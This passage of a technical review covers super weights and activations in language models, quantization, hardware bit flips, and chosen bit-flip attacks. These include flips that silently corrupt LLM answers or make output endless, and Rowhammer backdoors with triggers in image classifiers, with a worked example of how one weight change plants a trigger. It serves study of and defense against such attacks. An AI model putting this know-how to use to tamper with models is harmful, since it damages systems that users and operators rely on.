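| Input normalization only for the vectors that set attention scores | 10.0 | 42.0% | 92 |
| Dynamic Tanh, which squashes each entry separately, instead of normalization | 10.0 | 61.0% | 153 |
| A learned gate on each attention output | 10.0 | 4.5% | 202 |

Changing the normalization shrank the largest activations but left the sinks in place, so attention sinks do not require super activations. The gate, which scales each attention output according to the current token, nearly removed both the large activations and the sinks. None of the changes raised perplexity. Ordinary training settings had less influence. With different learning rates, weight decay or amounts of data, the largest activation ranged from about 1,400 to 12,000 but never disappeared.

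From these results, the paper concludes that super activations are a by-product of the standard design that language models don't need. Qiu and colleagues, most of them at Alibaba's Qwen Team, are more cautious about removing them. In their models with 2 billion weights, training failed when they capped activations at 100. With Dynamic Tanh, the models trained only at the lowest learning rate the team tried, and the final loss was about 0.25 higher, which corresponds to a perplexity nearly 30 percent higher.

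The two results for Dynamic Tanh conflict, possibly in part because the studies used different learning rates. Qiu and colleagues trained their standard model at a rate of 0.0043, more than ten times the 0.0003 in the other study. Dynamic Tanh may hurt performance only slightly when every model trains at a low rate, but much more when the standard model can use a higher one. Nobody has run the comparison that would settle this.

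Both groups agree that a model with explicit gates needs extreme values much less. When Qiu and colleagues put gates on attention and after normalization, the largest activation fell from about 6,000 to 430, and the final loss was slightly lower than in the standard model. They also report that released models show the same pattern. Qwen3-Next, which has gated attention, reached a maximum of 38.5 in the stream, while the ungated Qwen3-235B exceeded 1,000. OpenAI's GPT-OSS gives each attention head a learned place to put unused attention, and it shows no super activations either. Sun and colleagues proposed a similar remedy in 2024 and tested it on the small model GPT-2.

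None of these studies removed single weights from the redesigned models, so it remains unknown whether any of them still has a super weight.

Removing super activations also has little effect on some standard models. Owen, Chowdhury and colleagues (2025), in *A Refined Analysis of Massive Activations in LLMs*, set them to zero in a wide range of models. Perplexity on WikiText rose from 5 to 26 million in Mistral-7B and from 9 to about 6,200 in Llama-3.2-1B, but only from 6.08 to 6.23 in Microsoft's Phi-4 and from 5.49 to 5.52 in Google's Gemma-3-12B. The researchers found no clear feature that separates the two groups. They also found that the remedy tested on GPT-2 does not work in every model.

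Their results help with two of the disputed cases from the replication. Llama-3.2-1B does depend on its super activations, as expected from the damage caused by removing four of its weights. Gemma-2-9B went only from 6.38 to 7.09, so its lack of response to pruning may be real rather than a result of choosing the wrong weights.

### Importance and trainability

Subramanian and colleagues tested whether training only the few weights that matter most is an efficient way to adapt a model. They used OLMo-1B and OLMo-7B on the science questions of ARC-Easy. They compared this method with training randomly chosen weights and with LoRA (low-rank adaptation), which trains two small matrices and adds their product to a large weight matrix. The results for OLMo-1B were as follows.

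| Part trained | Numbers trained | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 60.7% |
| "Super weights" | 100 | 25.3% |
| "Super weights" | 4,096 | 26.3% |
| "Super weights" and their neighbors in the matrix | about 36,900 | 25.6% |
| Random weights in the down projections | 4,096 | 64.2% |
| LoRA on the down projections | 1.31 million | 68.8% |
| LoRA on the attention layers | 2.1 million | 66.9% |

Training 8,192 "super weights" also left accuracy at chance, about 25 percent, and the same happened with OLMo-7B. The random weights were in the same layers, so neither those layers nor the small number of trained weights can explain the collapse. LoRA on the attention layers improved accuracy without changing the down projections. A model can therefore need a weight to function without having to change that weight to learn something new.

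Nearly all the weights trained in the "super weights" experiment were large weights that nobody had shown to be indispensable. As with the removals, the paper is inconsistent about whether the positions came from a ranking by size or from spikes. Either way, the directory lists only two super weights for OLMo-1B and four for OLMo-7B, far too few to fill a set of 100. Training only the two super weights listed for OLMo-1B, or the 4,096 largest weights without those two, would have separated the effect of being a super weight from the effect of being large.

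The control with random weights is also weak evidence because it was run only once, on one model. Small differences in the table mean little because scores vary between runs. LoRA on the attention layers scored 66.9 percent in the run shown but averaged 62.9 percent over ten other runs, which is below the result for random weights. This variation is much too small to explain the fall to 25 percent.

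The cause of the collapse is less clear. Subramanian and colleagues propose a feedback loop in which large weights produce large activations, which produce large training updates. They say this is not a formal proof, and elsewhere in their analysis they argue that the training method shrinks updates at exactly these positions. The trained weights moved by only 8 percent on average. In the scaling experiment, modest increases in a super weight did little harm, so small changes to one or two super weights would hardly be enough to cause the collapse. Changing thousands of large weights together to fit the same 2,251 training questions might do more harm. This is consistent with the training loss falling while performance on other text collapsed.

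In an informal experiment posted on an online forum, an independent researcher tested whether training could repair a model that had lost a super weight. Setting one of OLMo-1B's two listed super weights to zero raised perplexity on a sample of WikiText-2 from 17.4 to 2,884. The damaged model placed Tokyo in "the ocean" and then repeated itself. The researcher froze the model and trained only a patch, a list of 8,192 numbers added to the weights that feed the same output as the deleted one, to reproduce the intact model's probabilities. After 400 steps on a laptop, perplexity was down to 25.2 and the model placed Tokyo in Japan. On a logarithmic scale, the patch had undone about 93 percent of the damage.

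The patch pointed in a very different direction from the original row of weights, with a cosine similarity of about 0.13, and was nearly three times as large, so it did not simply restore the old weight. Performance dropped considerably when the researcher kept only the patch's 16 largest entries, so the repair depended on many smaller entries.

This suggests that OLMo-1B depends on a certain pattern of outputs, which many combinations of weights can produce. The intact model uses one of these combinations and cannot switch to another without further training. The evidence is a single run on one small model, and a good score on encyclopedia text does not show that every ability returned. Still, the patch included the position of the deleted super weight, so training at such a position does not always end in collapse.

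### Keeping a few values exact

The values that make a model fragile also make it harder to compress. Suppose the activations of one token lie between −1 and 1. With 8 bits, round-to-nearest divides this range into 255 steps of about 0.008. If one activation is instead 1,000, the steps grow to almost 4, and nearly all the other values round to the same number. Rounding the large value too crudely would not solve this, because the model depends on it.

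Yu and colleagues avoided both problems by replacing the super activation with the median value, rounding everything to 8 bits, and then putting the original super activation back. The table shows perplexity on WikiText-2.

| Model | No rounding | Simple rounding | Super activation kept exact |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-7B | 5.68 | 5.83 | 5.74 |
| OLMo-1B | 10.12 | 10.79 | 10.23 |
| OLMo-7B | 7.51 | 8.70 | 7.80 |
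| Mistral-7B | 5.25 | 5.32 | 5.31 |

Keeping one number exact removed 60 percent of the harm from rounding in Llama-7B and about 80 percent in the two OLMo models. SmoothQuant, an established method that needs sample data to rescale every channel, reached 5.71 in Llama-7B. Mistral-7B gained almost nothing, but rounding had done it little harm. Yu and colleagues suspect that its normalization layers already shrink the super activation.

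For weights, they clipped all the outliers, rounded to 4 bits and restored only the super weight. Accuracy then fell more slowly as they increased the number of weights sharing a step size, which makes the file smaller. Two earlier methods also protect the super weight without targeting it specifically. AWQ multiplies it by 12 in Llama-7B before rounding, and SqueezeLLM stores the most extreme 0.05 percent of weights, which always include the super weights, at higher precision.

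Designs that prevent extreme activations reduce the need for such exceptions. Qiu and colleagues rounded weights and activations to 4 bits in two gated-attention models with about 24 billion weights. On a multilingual arithmetic test, the score fell from 59.3 to 52.6 percent in the model with ordinary normalization, and from 59.7 to 56.0 percent in the model with an additional gate after each normalization.

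## Random flips and chosen flips that destroy a model's function

Unlike the deliberate removals described so far, hardware faults flip bits at random. A random flip usually hits a weight that matters little, and the harm depends heavily on which of the weight's bits changes. A flip chosen for its effect can do as much damage as removing a super weight.

### What random flips do

Galil and colleagues reversed the signs of randomly selected weights in 48 image classifiers trained on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 categories. After 100,000 flips in each network, many stayed accurate, but 16 lost at least half of their accuracy. That many flips affects about 0.4 percent of the 26 million weights in ResNet-50 and 0.07 percent of the 138 million in VGG16.

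A network can survive this many random flips and still have weights where a single flip would destroy its function. If 100 of ResNet-50's weights were critical in this way, 100,000 random flips would hit 0.4 of them on average and would miss all 100 about two times in three.

An earlier study seems to contradict this picture of robustness. In *Terminal Brain Damage*, Hong, Frigo and colleagues (2019) flipped one bit at a time in 19 image classifiers. They called a weight vulnerable if flipping at least one of its bits made the network lose more than 10 percent of its accuracy. In 18 of the networks, 40 to 51 percent of the weights were vulnerable, and in the other, 99 percent were. Every network also had at least one weight in which a single flip removed over 90 percent of the accuracy.

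The two studies flipped different kinds of bits. A sign flip keeps a weight's size, while flipping the top exponent bit usually makes the weight enormous. Hong and colleagues found that nearly all the damage came from exponent bits. In the five networks where they compared flip directions, all of the roughly 1.6 million harmful flips turned a 0 into a 1. Flipping an exponent bit from 1 to 0 only shrinks the weight, which networks tolerate well.

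Close to half of the weights are vulnerable because most of these networks use ReLU, a function that turns negative activations into zero. An enormous positive weight produces an activation that outweighs all the others, but an enormous negative weight usually produces a negative activation, which ReLU sets to zero. The network in which 99 percent of the weights were vulnerable used a variant of ReLU that lets negative values through.

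Storing a small digit classifier's weights as 8-bit integers reduced the share vulnerable to bit flips from almost half, in 32-bit format, to none. In the 8-bit format, no flip can push a weight far outside its normal range.

Most random flips in a vulnerable weight do little damage, because only one or a few of its 32 bits are dangerous. Hong and colleagues estimate that one flip at a random position in VGG16 has at least a 1.3 percent chance of reducing its accuracy by more than 10 percent. If that chance is the same for every flip, 52 random flips are enough for a roughly even chance of such a drop. They also simulated untargeted Rowhammer faults in the memory of a running copy of VGG16, using records of which bits flip in 12 real sets of memory chips. On average, accuracy fell by more than 10 percent in 15.6 of the 25 runs per set, and only 6 of all 300 runs crashed the program.

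Hong and colleagues concluded in 2019 that sign flips cannot do severe damage, because they change a typical weight by at most 2, but Galil and colleagues later destroyed large classifiers with one or two sign flips. Hong and colleagues based their conclusion mostly on small networks. In the ImageNet classifiers, they tested only the top exponent bit in samples of 20,000 weights, so they could not have found rare weights whose signs are critical.

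Language models show a similar difference between sign and exponent bits. Galil and colleagues tested three reasoning models on 50 problems from MATH-500, flipping bits only in the first five blocks. After 100 random sign flips, accuracy fell from 94 to 92 percent for Nvidia's Nemotron Nano 8B and from 86 to 80 percent for Qwen3-4B. Qwen3-30B-A3B fell from 78 to 70 percent after 27 such flips. These losses amount to one, three and four problems, so some of the loss may be chance. But flipping the top exponent bit of one randomly chosen weight cut Qwen3-30B-A3B's accuracy to 6 percent. A fault that flips a random bit of a 16-bit weight has a one in 16 chance of hitting that bit.

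### Accidental errors in real training runs

Faulty hardware can flip stored bits, but it can also make a processor compute a wrong result without reporting an error, which engineers call silent data corruption. *Understanding Silent Data Corruption in LLM Training* (Ma, Pei and colleagues, 2025) cites two reports on how often this happens. Meta attributed six unplanned interruptions to it during 54 days of training Llama 3, and Google estimated one event every week or two while it trained Gemini.

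Ma and colleagues studied 15 machines that had failed a cloud provider's tests. They trained identical models on a faulty machine and a healthy one at the same time, with the order of operations fixed, so that any difference had to come from the hardware. Twelve of the 15 machines made errors inside the attention or feed-forward layers. On the worst machine, almost 3 percent of the attention layers' output values were wrong. On ten of the twelve, the share was below one in 60,000. The wrong values were sometimes off by more than 100 times their correct size.

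These errors had little effect on any single training step. The gradient, which training uses to adjust the weights, was never off by more than 5.1 percent of its norm. As errors accumulated during pretraining, the training loss stayed almost identical to the healthy machine's, but the weights of the two models drifted steadily apart. The drift rate was similar on most of the faulty machines, even though their error rates differed widely. The faults therefore seem only to have started a divergence that training itself then widened.

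The team also fine-tuned Mistral-7B on six sets of multiple-choice questions. Most of the resulting models were about as accurate as the one from the healthy machine, and they disagreed with it no more often than a model trained on the same data in a different order did. In one run, however, the loss spiked near the end, too late for further training to repair the damage, and the model scored zero on a test where the healthy machine's model scored 90.8 percent. Other runs had recovered from loss spikes that came earlier in training.

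Altenbernd and Wiesner (2026), in *Exploring Silent Data Corruption as a Reliability Challenge in LLM Training*, studied intermittent errors under controlled conditions in Llama-type models with 60 million to 1.3 billion weights. They saw the same range of outcomes, from short spikes in the loss to lasting divergence of the weights. In some cases, "not a number" values spread through the computation. Repeating the latest training step whenever an update looked suspicious was an effective remedy.

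Both studies concern training, where later steps can make up for an error, but a finished model gets no such correction. Neither measured how often accidental flips harm models in everyday use.

### Chosen flips in image networks

Research on chosen flips expanded in 2019, when Rakin, He and Fan published the Bit-Flip Attack, which used sample data to find damaging bits. Galil and colleagues compare it with later methods on ResNet-50. In their table, the 2019 attack removed 99.7 percent of the network's accuracy with 5 flips, although they give the number as 11 in the text. DeepHammer (2020) removed 75.4 percent with 23 flips, and ZeBRA (2021) also needed 5 flips but used no real data. Galil and colleagues' own method removed 99.4 percent with a single sign flip. They describe the networks in this comparison as 8-bit in one place and full-precision in another, so the exact order of the methods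 means little, but the comparison does show that a handful of flips has been enough to destroy a network's accuracy since 2019.

Two sign flips cut ResNet-50's accuracy from 80.4 percent to about 0.2 percent, which is the 99.8 percent relative drop reported at the start. Guessing among 1,000 categories would give 0.1 percent.

The damage depends on whether the person choosing the flips can run the network or only read its stored weights. Galil and colleagues had to run the network once on random input to reach 99.8 percent. When they could only read the weights, two flips reduced ResNet-50's accuracy by just 6.6 percent, and ten flips reduced it by 51.9 percent. (Their comparison table lists 99.7 percent for this weaker version at eight flips, but their full results list 40.8.) EfficientNet-B7 and ResNet-152 lost no more than a third of their accuracy to ten flips with either version. But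 42 of the 48 networks lost more than 60 percent to ten flips with either version, and larger networks were no safer than smaller ones.

A flip in a classifier can also damage systems built on top of it. Mask R-CNN finds and outlines objects in a picture, using an image network such as ResNet-50 to extract features. One sign flip in that network cut Mask R-CNN's average precision at locating objects from 0.38 to 0.01, on a scale from 0 to 1. In one example, a version with a larger feature network still outlined a dog accurately after the flip but labeled it incorrectly.

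In image networks, chosen sign flips often did more harm than chosen exponent flips, even though an exponent flip changes a weight far more. Ten sign flips reduced EfficientNet-B0's accuracy by 95.8 percent, while ten exponent flips reduced it by 37.4 percent. In ResNet-18, exponent flips did more harm, reducing accuracy by 99.9 percent, compared with 70.6 percent for sign flips. Galil and colleagues call sign flips the more consistently destructive kind, but sign flips did more harm in only 6 of the 11 networks in their table. Functions like ReLU may partly explain why exponent flips can do less harm. If an exponent flip makes a weight hugely negative, ReLU can set its output to zero, and the network loses one feature, whereas a sign flip leaves the feature active but wrong.

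### Why early layers are fragile

A flip's location matters as much as its type. Galil and colleagues confined the chosen sign flips to different parts of ShuffleNetV2, a compact image classifier. The table shows the percentage of its accuracy that the network lost in each case.

| Layers open to flips | 1 flip | 2 flips | 3 flips | 5 flips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First layer only | 59.5 | 53.7 | 82.4 | 88.5 |
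| First 10 layers | 93.9 | 99.6 | 99.6 | 99.8 |
| Last 10 layers | 0.01 | 0.04 | 0.06 | 0.17 |

In ShuffleNetV2, one flip among the first ten layers did more than 9,000 times as much harm as one among the last ten. Weight size does not explain this difference, because the model's largest weights are mostly in its later layers.

Galil and colleagues' explanation is that every later layer builds on the early ones. The first layers of an image network detect simple features such as edges and textures, and later layers combine these into shapes and objects. If an edge detector sends a false signal, everything that depends on edges receives it. Their mathematical version of this argument only puts an upper bound on how much the later layers could amplify an error. It does not prove that the layers do amplify errors, and Galil and colleagues present it as motivation for a mainly experimental finding.

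The design of image networks probably adds to the effect. In a typical network, the first filters move two pixels at a time across a 224-by-224-pixel image, so each of their weights is used at 12,544 positions. By the last layers the grid has usually shrunk to 7 by 7, so each weight there is used at only 49. A first layer also tends to have a few dozen filters, while a late layer may have a thousand or more, so each first-layer filter produces a larger share of its layer's output.

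The pattern is less reliable in language models. Qwen3-30B-A3B and Nemotron Nano were most vulnerable to flips in the first five blocks. But in Qwen3-4B, 30 chosen flips in those blocks reduced accuracy by only 2.3 percent, while 14 chosen from the whole model destroyed it.

### When a second flip undoes the first

In the first row of the table, two flips did less damage than one. Flips inside a single filter can cancel, as in the earlier example of the edge detector. Galil and colleagues extend that calculation from one picture to the average over many. If the signs of weights w_i and w_j flip, the mean squared error in the filter's output is

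4 (w_i² Σ_ii + w_j² Σ_jj + 2 w_i w_j Σ_ij)

Here Σ_ii and Σ_jj are the variances of the two inputs, and Σ_ij is their covariance, which is positive when the inputs tend to rise and fall together. The formula assumes that the inputs average zero. The last term is negative if the weights have opposite signs and the inputs are positively correlated. Both conditions are common in edge detectors.

For two weights w and −w whose inputs each have variance v and have correlation r, the formula simplifies to 8w²v(1 − r). A single flip gives 4w²v, so a second flip reduces the average error whenever the correlation is above 0.5. At a correlation of 0.9, two flips cause a fifth as much average error as one.

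Two sign flips in MobileNetV3-Large removed 81 percent of its accuracy. Adding a third flip in the same filter as the second reduced the accuracy loss to 47 percent, while adding it in a different filter increased the loss to 94 percent.

### Chosen flips in language models

Early results for language models differed. Guo, Chakrabarti and Fan (2025), in *SBFA*, recount an experiment in which Qwen-1.8B still judged whether film reviews were positive with 94 percent accuracy after 500 sign flips. Xu, Peng and colleagues (2025), in *SilentStriker*, recount the GenBFA experiment, in which three flips reduced Llama-3-8B's MMLU score from 67 percent to zero and left it writing gibberish. The results most likely differed because the two experiments chose different bits to flip.

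More recent studies have produced several kinds of failure, and the table gives one example from each study. All four teams changed the stored numbers in software, and none reports flipping bits in the physical memory of a running model.

| Study | Model and number format | Bits flipped | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Galil and colleagues | Qwen3-30B-A3B-Thinking, floating point | 2 | 78% → 0% on 50 problems from MATH-500 |
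| Guo and colleagues | Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, bfloat16 | 1 | 68% → 0% on 100 MMLU questions |
| Xu and colleagues | Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, 8-bit integers | 50 | 65.7% → 7.6% on GSM8K, with mostly readable text |
| Lin and colleagues | Mixtral-8x7B, format not given in the main text | 111 | Answers about 26 times as long on a news-sorting test |

The two sign flips in Qwen3-30B-A3B-Thinking were in the down projections of two different experts in early blocks. Super weights also lie in early down projections, so the search for damaging flips and the search for super weights may have found the same weak points. After the flips, the model repeated "I'm going to help you with the solution" instead of solving the problem.

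Galil and colleagues examined one exponent flip that also reduced this mixture-of-experts model's accuracy to zero. The damaged expert processed only about 4 percent of the tokens. The answer was gibberish from the first word, even though the model did not use that expert to generate the first several words. The model had used it while processing the question, and the attention layers then carried the corrupted activations of those tokens into every word of the answer.

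#### One flip within the normal range

Guo and colleagues allowed only flips that kept the changed weight between the smallest and largest values already in its layer, which ruled out the enormous values that exponent flips can produce.

In bfloat16, a single chosen flip still reduced accuracy to zero on both MMLU and the film reviews for all seven models tested, which had 1.7 billion to 14 billion weights. With 8-bit integers, one flip pushed accuracy below the level of guessing in 11 of 14 combinations of model and test, and the other three took 3, 5 and 7 flips. Compact integer formats therefore protect a model much better against random flips than against chosen ones.

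These results are best cases for the attacker, because Guo and colleagues report the best of three runs and chose each flip by its effect on the same 100 questions used for the reported score. But luck is very unlikely to explain a fall from 68 correct answers to none, and the damage carried over to other tests. The flips selected with MMLU also reduced the scores of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B to zero on GSM8K.

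A score of zero on a test with four options is well below the 25 percent expected from guessing. The researchers gave credit only when the model's output exactly matched the correct answer, so a model that no longer writes a usable answer scores zero. On ARC-Easy, the same two damaged models scored 32 and 41 percent, still above guessing, probably because that test only compared the probabilities of the listed answers.

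Damaging bits were also more numerous than super weights. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the team found 52 bits that could each, when flipped alone, push MMLU accuracy below random guessing. Many were in one early down-projection matrix, but the team still found 18 when they excluded that matrix from the search.

One likely reason is that a flip can make a weight much larger, while removal only sets it to zero. If an unimportant weight multiplies a very large input, raising it from 0.02 to 1 adds a large error to the output. Every weight in the same column of the down projection multiplies that input, so flipping any of them could damage the model, even if it needs only one of them. Guo and colleagues did not test this explanation.

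#### Readable text with wrong answers

A model that writes gibberish is easy to notice, so Xu and colleagues looked for flips that make a model wrong while its text still reads normally. They tested five models with 3 billion to 32 billion weights, using 50 flips for 8-bit weights and 100 flips for a 4-bit floating-point format. Accuracy on GSM8K fell below 13 percent in every case. The damaged 8-bit Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct answered Mauna Kea instead of Mount Everest when asked for the tallest mountain in the world.

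The claim that the text stays natural is weaker than the claim about accuracy. GPT-4o rated the output from 0 to 100, and on GSM8K the rating for the 8-bit Llama model fell only from 66.0 to 63.0. But the researchers had told GPT-4o to be as generous as possible and to give 60 to 80 points even to meaningless text if it contained recognizable words or phrases. At least one sample answer would not pass as a normal mistake. When asked for the boiling point of water in Celsius, the model replied that it was "looking for a simple answer of around 3 numbers."

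Perplexity, which does not depend on a lenient judge, rose from 19.5 to 60.4 in the same model and from 20.7 to 152.9 in the 4-bit version. GenBFA's method raised it to 550,000 with the same number of flips. Anyone with the intact model for comparison could clearly see the damage, but a user who sees only a few answers might mistake its effects for ordinary errors.

#### Text that does not stop

A language model ends its answer by producing a special end-of-text token. Lin and colleagues found that in mixture-of-experts models, some experts are active much more often when this token is due. To send fewer tokens to those experts, they flipped three bits in the routers for each one, or 6 to 120 bits in total, depending on the model and the setting. The answers grew longer in all four models tested, and a service that charges by the token would bill its customers for the extra text.

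The paper calls this infinite generation, meaning that the model reached the limit of 1,024 tokens. The percentage increases can mislead because they depend on how long the normal answer is. If a one-word answer normally has 4 tokens, reaching the limit is an increase of 25,500 percent. On a test with longer answers, the 111 flips that lengthened Mixtral's news labels 26-fold added only 48 percent. The average increase of 5,912 percent in the abstract comes from an experiment in which the researchers switched the experts off by hand, not from bit flips. They also switched experts off by hand in their tests on coding agents.

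Some models remained useful while they rambled. Mixtral's accuracy at sorting news fell only from 83.8 to 80.0 percent after the 111 flips. DeepSeek-V2-Lite's accuracy on the same test fell from 81 to 16 percent after 120 flips. Its accuracy on film reviews fell from 91.9 percent to zero, and its perplexity was about 92,000. Lin and colleagues take the low perplexity of most other damaged models as a sign that their text was still coherent. That inference is doubtful for text that loops, because a sentence the model has already repeated many times is very easy to predict.

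## Bit flips that plant a hidden behavior

The flips described so far made a network worse at most of what it does. An attacker can also choose flips that make the network give a preset answer when its input contains a particular signal, but leave it working normally otherwise. Security researchers call this hidden behavior a backdoor and the signal its trigger. In an image classifier, the trigger can be a small patch that makes the network label any picture with the patch in one corner as a bird.

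### Two conditions at once

Tol, Islam and colleagues (2021), in *Don't Knock! Rowhammer at the Backdoor of DNN Models*, define a backdoor as a hidden feature that changes a network's behavior only for a particular type of input. Researchers therefore report both the attack success rate, which is the share of triggered inputs that receive the attacker's chosen answer, and clean accuracy, which is the accuracy on ordinary inputs. For the attack to work well, the success rate should be high and clean accuracy should barely change.

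Success rate and clean accuracy each mean little alone, because a working backdoor needs both to be high. If the target class is "bird", a network that labels every image a bird has a success rate of 100 percent, but its clean accuracy on a balanced test with ten classes is 10 percent. Tol and colleagues came very close to this in a ResNet-32 specially trained to resist bit flips, where one set of 112 flips redirected 98.5 percent of triggered images and left clean accuracy at 9.9 percent. Another set of 112 flips kept clean accuracy at 89.7 percent but redirected only 43.4 percent of triggered images, so neither set produced a working backdoor.

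Planting a backdoor is harder than destroying a network, which any large error can do. A backdoor needs an error that appears on one kind of input and almost nowhere else. Most damaging flips don't work as backdoors because they corrupt activations that the network uses for nearly every input.

Bit flips have both destroyed VGG-16 and planted a backdoor in it on CIFAR-10, a set of 60,000 small photographs in ten classes. The destructive flips of Hong and colleagues and of DeepHammer reduced its accuracy to about 10 percent, the same as guessing. Tol and colleagues used 100 flips to plant a backdoor that redirected 90.9 percent of triggered images. Clean accuracy fell only from 92.7 to 92.6 percent, so an ordinary accuracy test would have found nothing wrong. On triggered images, accuracy was 18 percent, almost as low as that of the destroyed networks.

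### How one weight can treat two inputs differently

The effect of changing a weight is proportional to the feature value it multiplies. If that value is near zero on ordinary inputs and large when the trigger is present, the change can alter the network's behavior on triggered inputs while having little effect on ordinary ones.

Imagine a classifier that adds up a score for "cat" and a score for "dog" and picks the higher one. For one photo of a cat, all but one of the features give 6 points to cat and 2 to dog. The remaining feature has a value of 0.05 on this photo and a weight of 0.2 for each class. The trigger raises that feature to 8 and, in this idealized case, leaves the others unchanged. Suppose someone changes the feature's weight for dog from 0.2 to 1.2.

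| Network and photo | Cat score | Dog score | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intact, ordinary photo | 6.01 | 2.01 | Cat |
| Intact, photo with trigger | 7.60 | 3.60 | Cat |
| Altered, ordinary photo | 6.01 | 2.06 | Cat |
| Altered, photo with trigger | 7.60 | 11.60 | Dog |

The change adds 0.05 to the dog score on the ordinary photo and 8 on the triggered one. In the intact network, the cat score is 4 higher than the dog score for both photos, so only the second addition changes the answer. With these numbers, any increase in the weight between 0.5 and 80 would have the same effect. With a smaller increase, the network would still classify the triggered photo as a cat, and with a larger one, it would classify the ordinary photo as a dog too.

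An exponent flip that raises a weight to 10^38 puts it far above the upper limit. The choice of feature matters just as much. If the altered weight multiplied a feature with a value of 5 on ordinary cat photos, the same increase of 1 would add 5 to their dog scores, and clean accuracy would collapse. Even a well-placed change causes some errors, because the correct class leads by a smaller margin on some photos than on others. For example, an ordinary photo on which cat led by only 0.03 would be classified as a dog.

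A super weight works by the same arithmetic, but its input is large for nearly every text, while in the backdoored classifier the input is large only when the trigger is present.

### From 84 flips to one

*TBT* (Rakin, He and Fan, 2019) introduced the Targeted Bit Trojan, which the paper presents as the first backdoor planted by bit flips in a finished network. In its best-known result, reported in the abstract, 84 flips among the 88 million bits of an 8-bit ResNet-18 redirected 92 percent of CIFAR-10 test images. The abstract omits the drop in clean accuracy from 91.9 to 82.3 percent, which a routine test could well reveal. With 413 flips, the success rate was 93.2 percent and clean accuracy was 89.1 percent, so the attack with fewer flips reduced clean accuracy more.

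The method's results also varied widely. In ResNet-18, success rates ranged from 81 to 99 percent depending on which of the ten classes was the target. For VGG-16 on photographs of house numbers, clean accuracy fell from 99.6 to 73.9 percent and the success rate was 73.8 percent, so the attack met neither condition.

Bai, Wu and colleagues (2021) used no trigger in *Targeted Attack against Deep Neural Networks via Flipping Limited Weight Bits*. They picked 1,000 images and searched separately for flips that would make the network give each one a chosen wrong label. In an 8-bit ResNet-18 trained on ImageNet, all 1,000 attempts succeeded, with an average of 7.4 flips, and accuracy on other images fell from 69.50 to 69.41 percent. This is the narrowest form of redirection, since each new image needs new flips.

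A loss of 0.09 points is about 45 of the 50,000 images in the ImageNet test. Each class has only 50 test images, so the errors could be scattered across classes or cover nearly all of one class, and average accuracy would be the same either way. On CIFAR-10, where each class is a tenth of the test, a similar attack with 5.6 flips lowered accuracy by 4 points, from 92.2 to 88.2 percent.

Tol and colleagues were the first to plant a backdoor by flipping bits in real memory, where only a small fraction of cells can flip at all. In an 8-bit ResNet-20 on CIFAR-10, which had a clean accuracy of 91.8 percent, they changed 10 of 2.2 million bits. In software, the altered network had a success rate of 94.6 percent and a clean accuracy of 91.2 percent. On hardware the figures were 92.7 and 89.0 percent. (At one point their introduction gives the software figures as the hardware result.)

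Ten flips were enough only for that small network. An 8-bit ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet took 1,475 flips in memory. The attack succeeded 96.2 percent of the time, but accuracy on clean images dropped from 76.1 to 68.9 percent.

All three of these studies used networks stored as 8-bit integers. Li, Meng and colleagues (2025), in *Rowhammer-Based Trojan Injection*, turned to full-precision (32-bit floating-point) classifiers and got the count down to one. Their method, OneFlip, produced these results:

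| Network | Test images | Clean accuracy before | Points lost | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | CIFAR-10 | 87.45% | 0.01 | 99.96% |
| VGG-16 | German traffic signs | 90.85% | 0.16 | 99.35% |
| PreAct-ResNet-18 | CIFAR-100 | 74.96% | 0.05 | 99.93% |
| ViT-B-16, a vision transformer | ImageNet | 81.07% | 0.003 | 99.33% |

On these figures, OneFlip meets both conditions almost perfectly. The accuracy loss for the vision transformer is equivalent to one or two images in 50,000. *Backdoor Attacks on Neural Networks via One-Bit Flip* also reports a one-flip backdoor for quantized networks, so the result does not depend on floating-point storage.

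### The same attack on different memory chips

OneFlip's table describes a network with one changed bit, but Rowhammer often flips other bits nearby. Roy, Wang and colleagues measured the effect of these extra flips in *ROBBIN* (August 2026) by repeating earlier attacks on three DDR4 memory modules from different makers.

OneFlip reduced the full-precision VGG-16's clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 93.3 percent to 75.2, 52.5 and 66.7 percent on the three memory modules, with attack success rates of 77.3, 85.6 and 70.1 percent. The attack on ResNet-20 worked well on the module with the fewest flippable cells, but on the worst module the success rate was 66.7 percent and clean accuracy was 64.2 percent. In these cases the accidental flips partly destroyed the network, as random exponent flips usually do.

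The 2021 method of Tol and colleagues, which targets 8-bit networks, failed differently. It kept VGG-16's clean accuracy at about 92 percent, but the attack's success rate was only 63 percent.

Roy and colleagues ran these comparisons to promote their own method, and they gave every method a trigger of the same size in the same place, which may not have suited the older ones. Still, results varied so much between memory modules that a result from one is a poor guide to the result from another.

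ROBBIN accounts for the accidental flips from the start. It reached a success rate close to 90 percent with clean accuracy above 83 percent in ResNet-20 and VGG-16, in both number formats and on all three modules. This took 70 to 86 flips in the 8-bit ResNet-20 and 201 to 434 in the 8-bit VGG-16, many more than the titles of earlier papers suggest.

The description of clean accuracy as "nearly unchanged" fits some networks better than others. The 8-bit VGG-16 lost about 2 points. The 8-bit ResNet-20 fell from 90.7 to an average of 85.4 percent, so it made over 50 percent more mistakes on ordinary images. Roy and colleagues also acknowledge that their method monitors only total accuracy, not the accuracy of each class, so the extra mistakes may be concentrated in a few classes.

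They tried one larger network, an 8-bit ResNet-50. On CIFAR-10, the success rate was 84.4 percent and clean accuracy fell from 90.9 to 87.3 percent. On ImageNet, the success rate was 97.7 percent and clean accuracy fell from 88.8 to 84.9 percent. The starting accuracy of 88.8 percent is far above the 76.1 percent that Tol and colleagues give for a ResNet-50 on ImageNet, so the two papers may use different accuracy measures.

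### What the number of flips leaves out

When an attack combines a flipped bit with a trigger, the trigger may account for much of the effect. When Roy and colleagues showed triggered images to an unaltered ResNet-20, the trigger alone misled the 8-bit version on 62 percent of them and the full-precision version on 49 percent. On one of the memory modules, the flips raised these rates to 95 and 90 percent. The altered weights therefore account for 33 and 41 percentage points, and the rest comes from a weakness that the intact network already had.

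A result from Tol and colleagues supports the same conclusion, though less clearly. In the memory they used, only one of the 95 flips that the Targeted Bit Trojan needed in ResNet-18 was possible. With that one flip, the trigger still redirected 48 percent of the images. In ResNet-20, where one flip of 44 was possible, it redirected less than 5 percent. The effect of a trigger alone evidently varies a lot from case to case, and a success rate is hard to interpret without the rate for the same trigger on the intact network.

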